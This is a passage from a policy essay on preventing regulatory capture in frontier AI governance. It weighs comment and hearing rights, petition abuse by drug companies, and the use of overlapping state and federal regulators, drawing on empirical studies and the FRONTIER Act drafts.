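The right to comment on a proposed rule is a weak protection against capture. Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined 40 rules from four American agencies and about 1,700 comments on them. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change the final rules in the direction businesses wanted.

A right to question the regulator's experts can achieve more. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took part in federal hearings on emergency cooling systems for nuclear reactors. Its lawyers and scientists revealed serious doubts among the government's own specialists, and the government tightened its rules the next year. But the hearings lasted well over a year, which is far too long for a decision about one AI model. Hearings like these would better suit a general rule, such as the minimum standard for a safety framework.

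Companies can also abuse these rights. Anyone may petition the FDA to examine a problem with a drug, and brand-name manufacturers have used such petitions to delay cheaper generic versions. Carrier and Minniti (2016) found that brand-name companies filed about nine in ten petitions of one important type, and that the FDA rejected about nine in ten. An AI developer could similarly challenge a competitor's permit in the name of safety.

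*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI may threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who would then also have reasons to influence a central regulator. A right to appear at a hearing should therefore probably come with limits on delay and public money for groups that have relevant expertise but no commercial interest.

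### Several overlapping regulators

If several regulators oversee a company, it has to capture more than one of them. Banking is an unusually good test of this idea because state and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Since they examine the same banks, differences in how they rate them come from the supervisors. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did.

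Overlapping regulators failed in the case of the OTS because a bank could choose the more lenient one. An AI developer should therefore have to satisfy both regulators, or face them in turn. Trahan's November outline comes close to this by letting states set stricter rules than the federal ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would remove much of this protection, because a company that had weakened the federal rules would no longer face stricter state rules in those areas.

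Overlap between agencies can delay releases, especially under permits. If two agencies each took eight weeks to review a model in turn, a developer would wait almost four months. The agencies could shorten the wait by sharing test results and reviewing the model at the same time, and each could still reach its own decision. In inspections and investigations, a second agency can look for what the first one missed without holding up a release.
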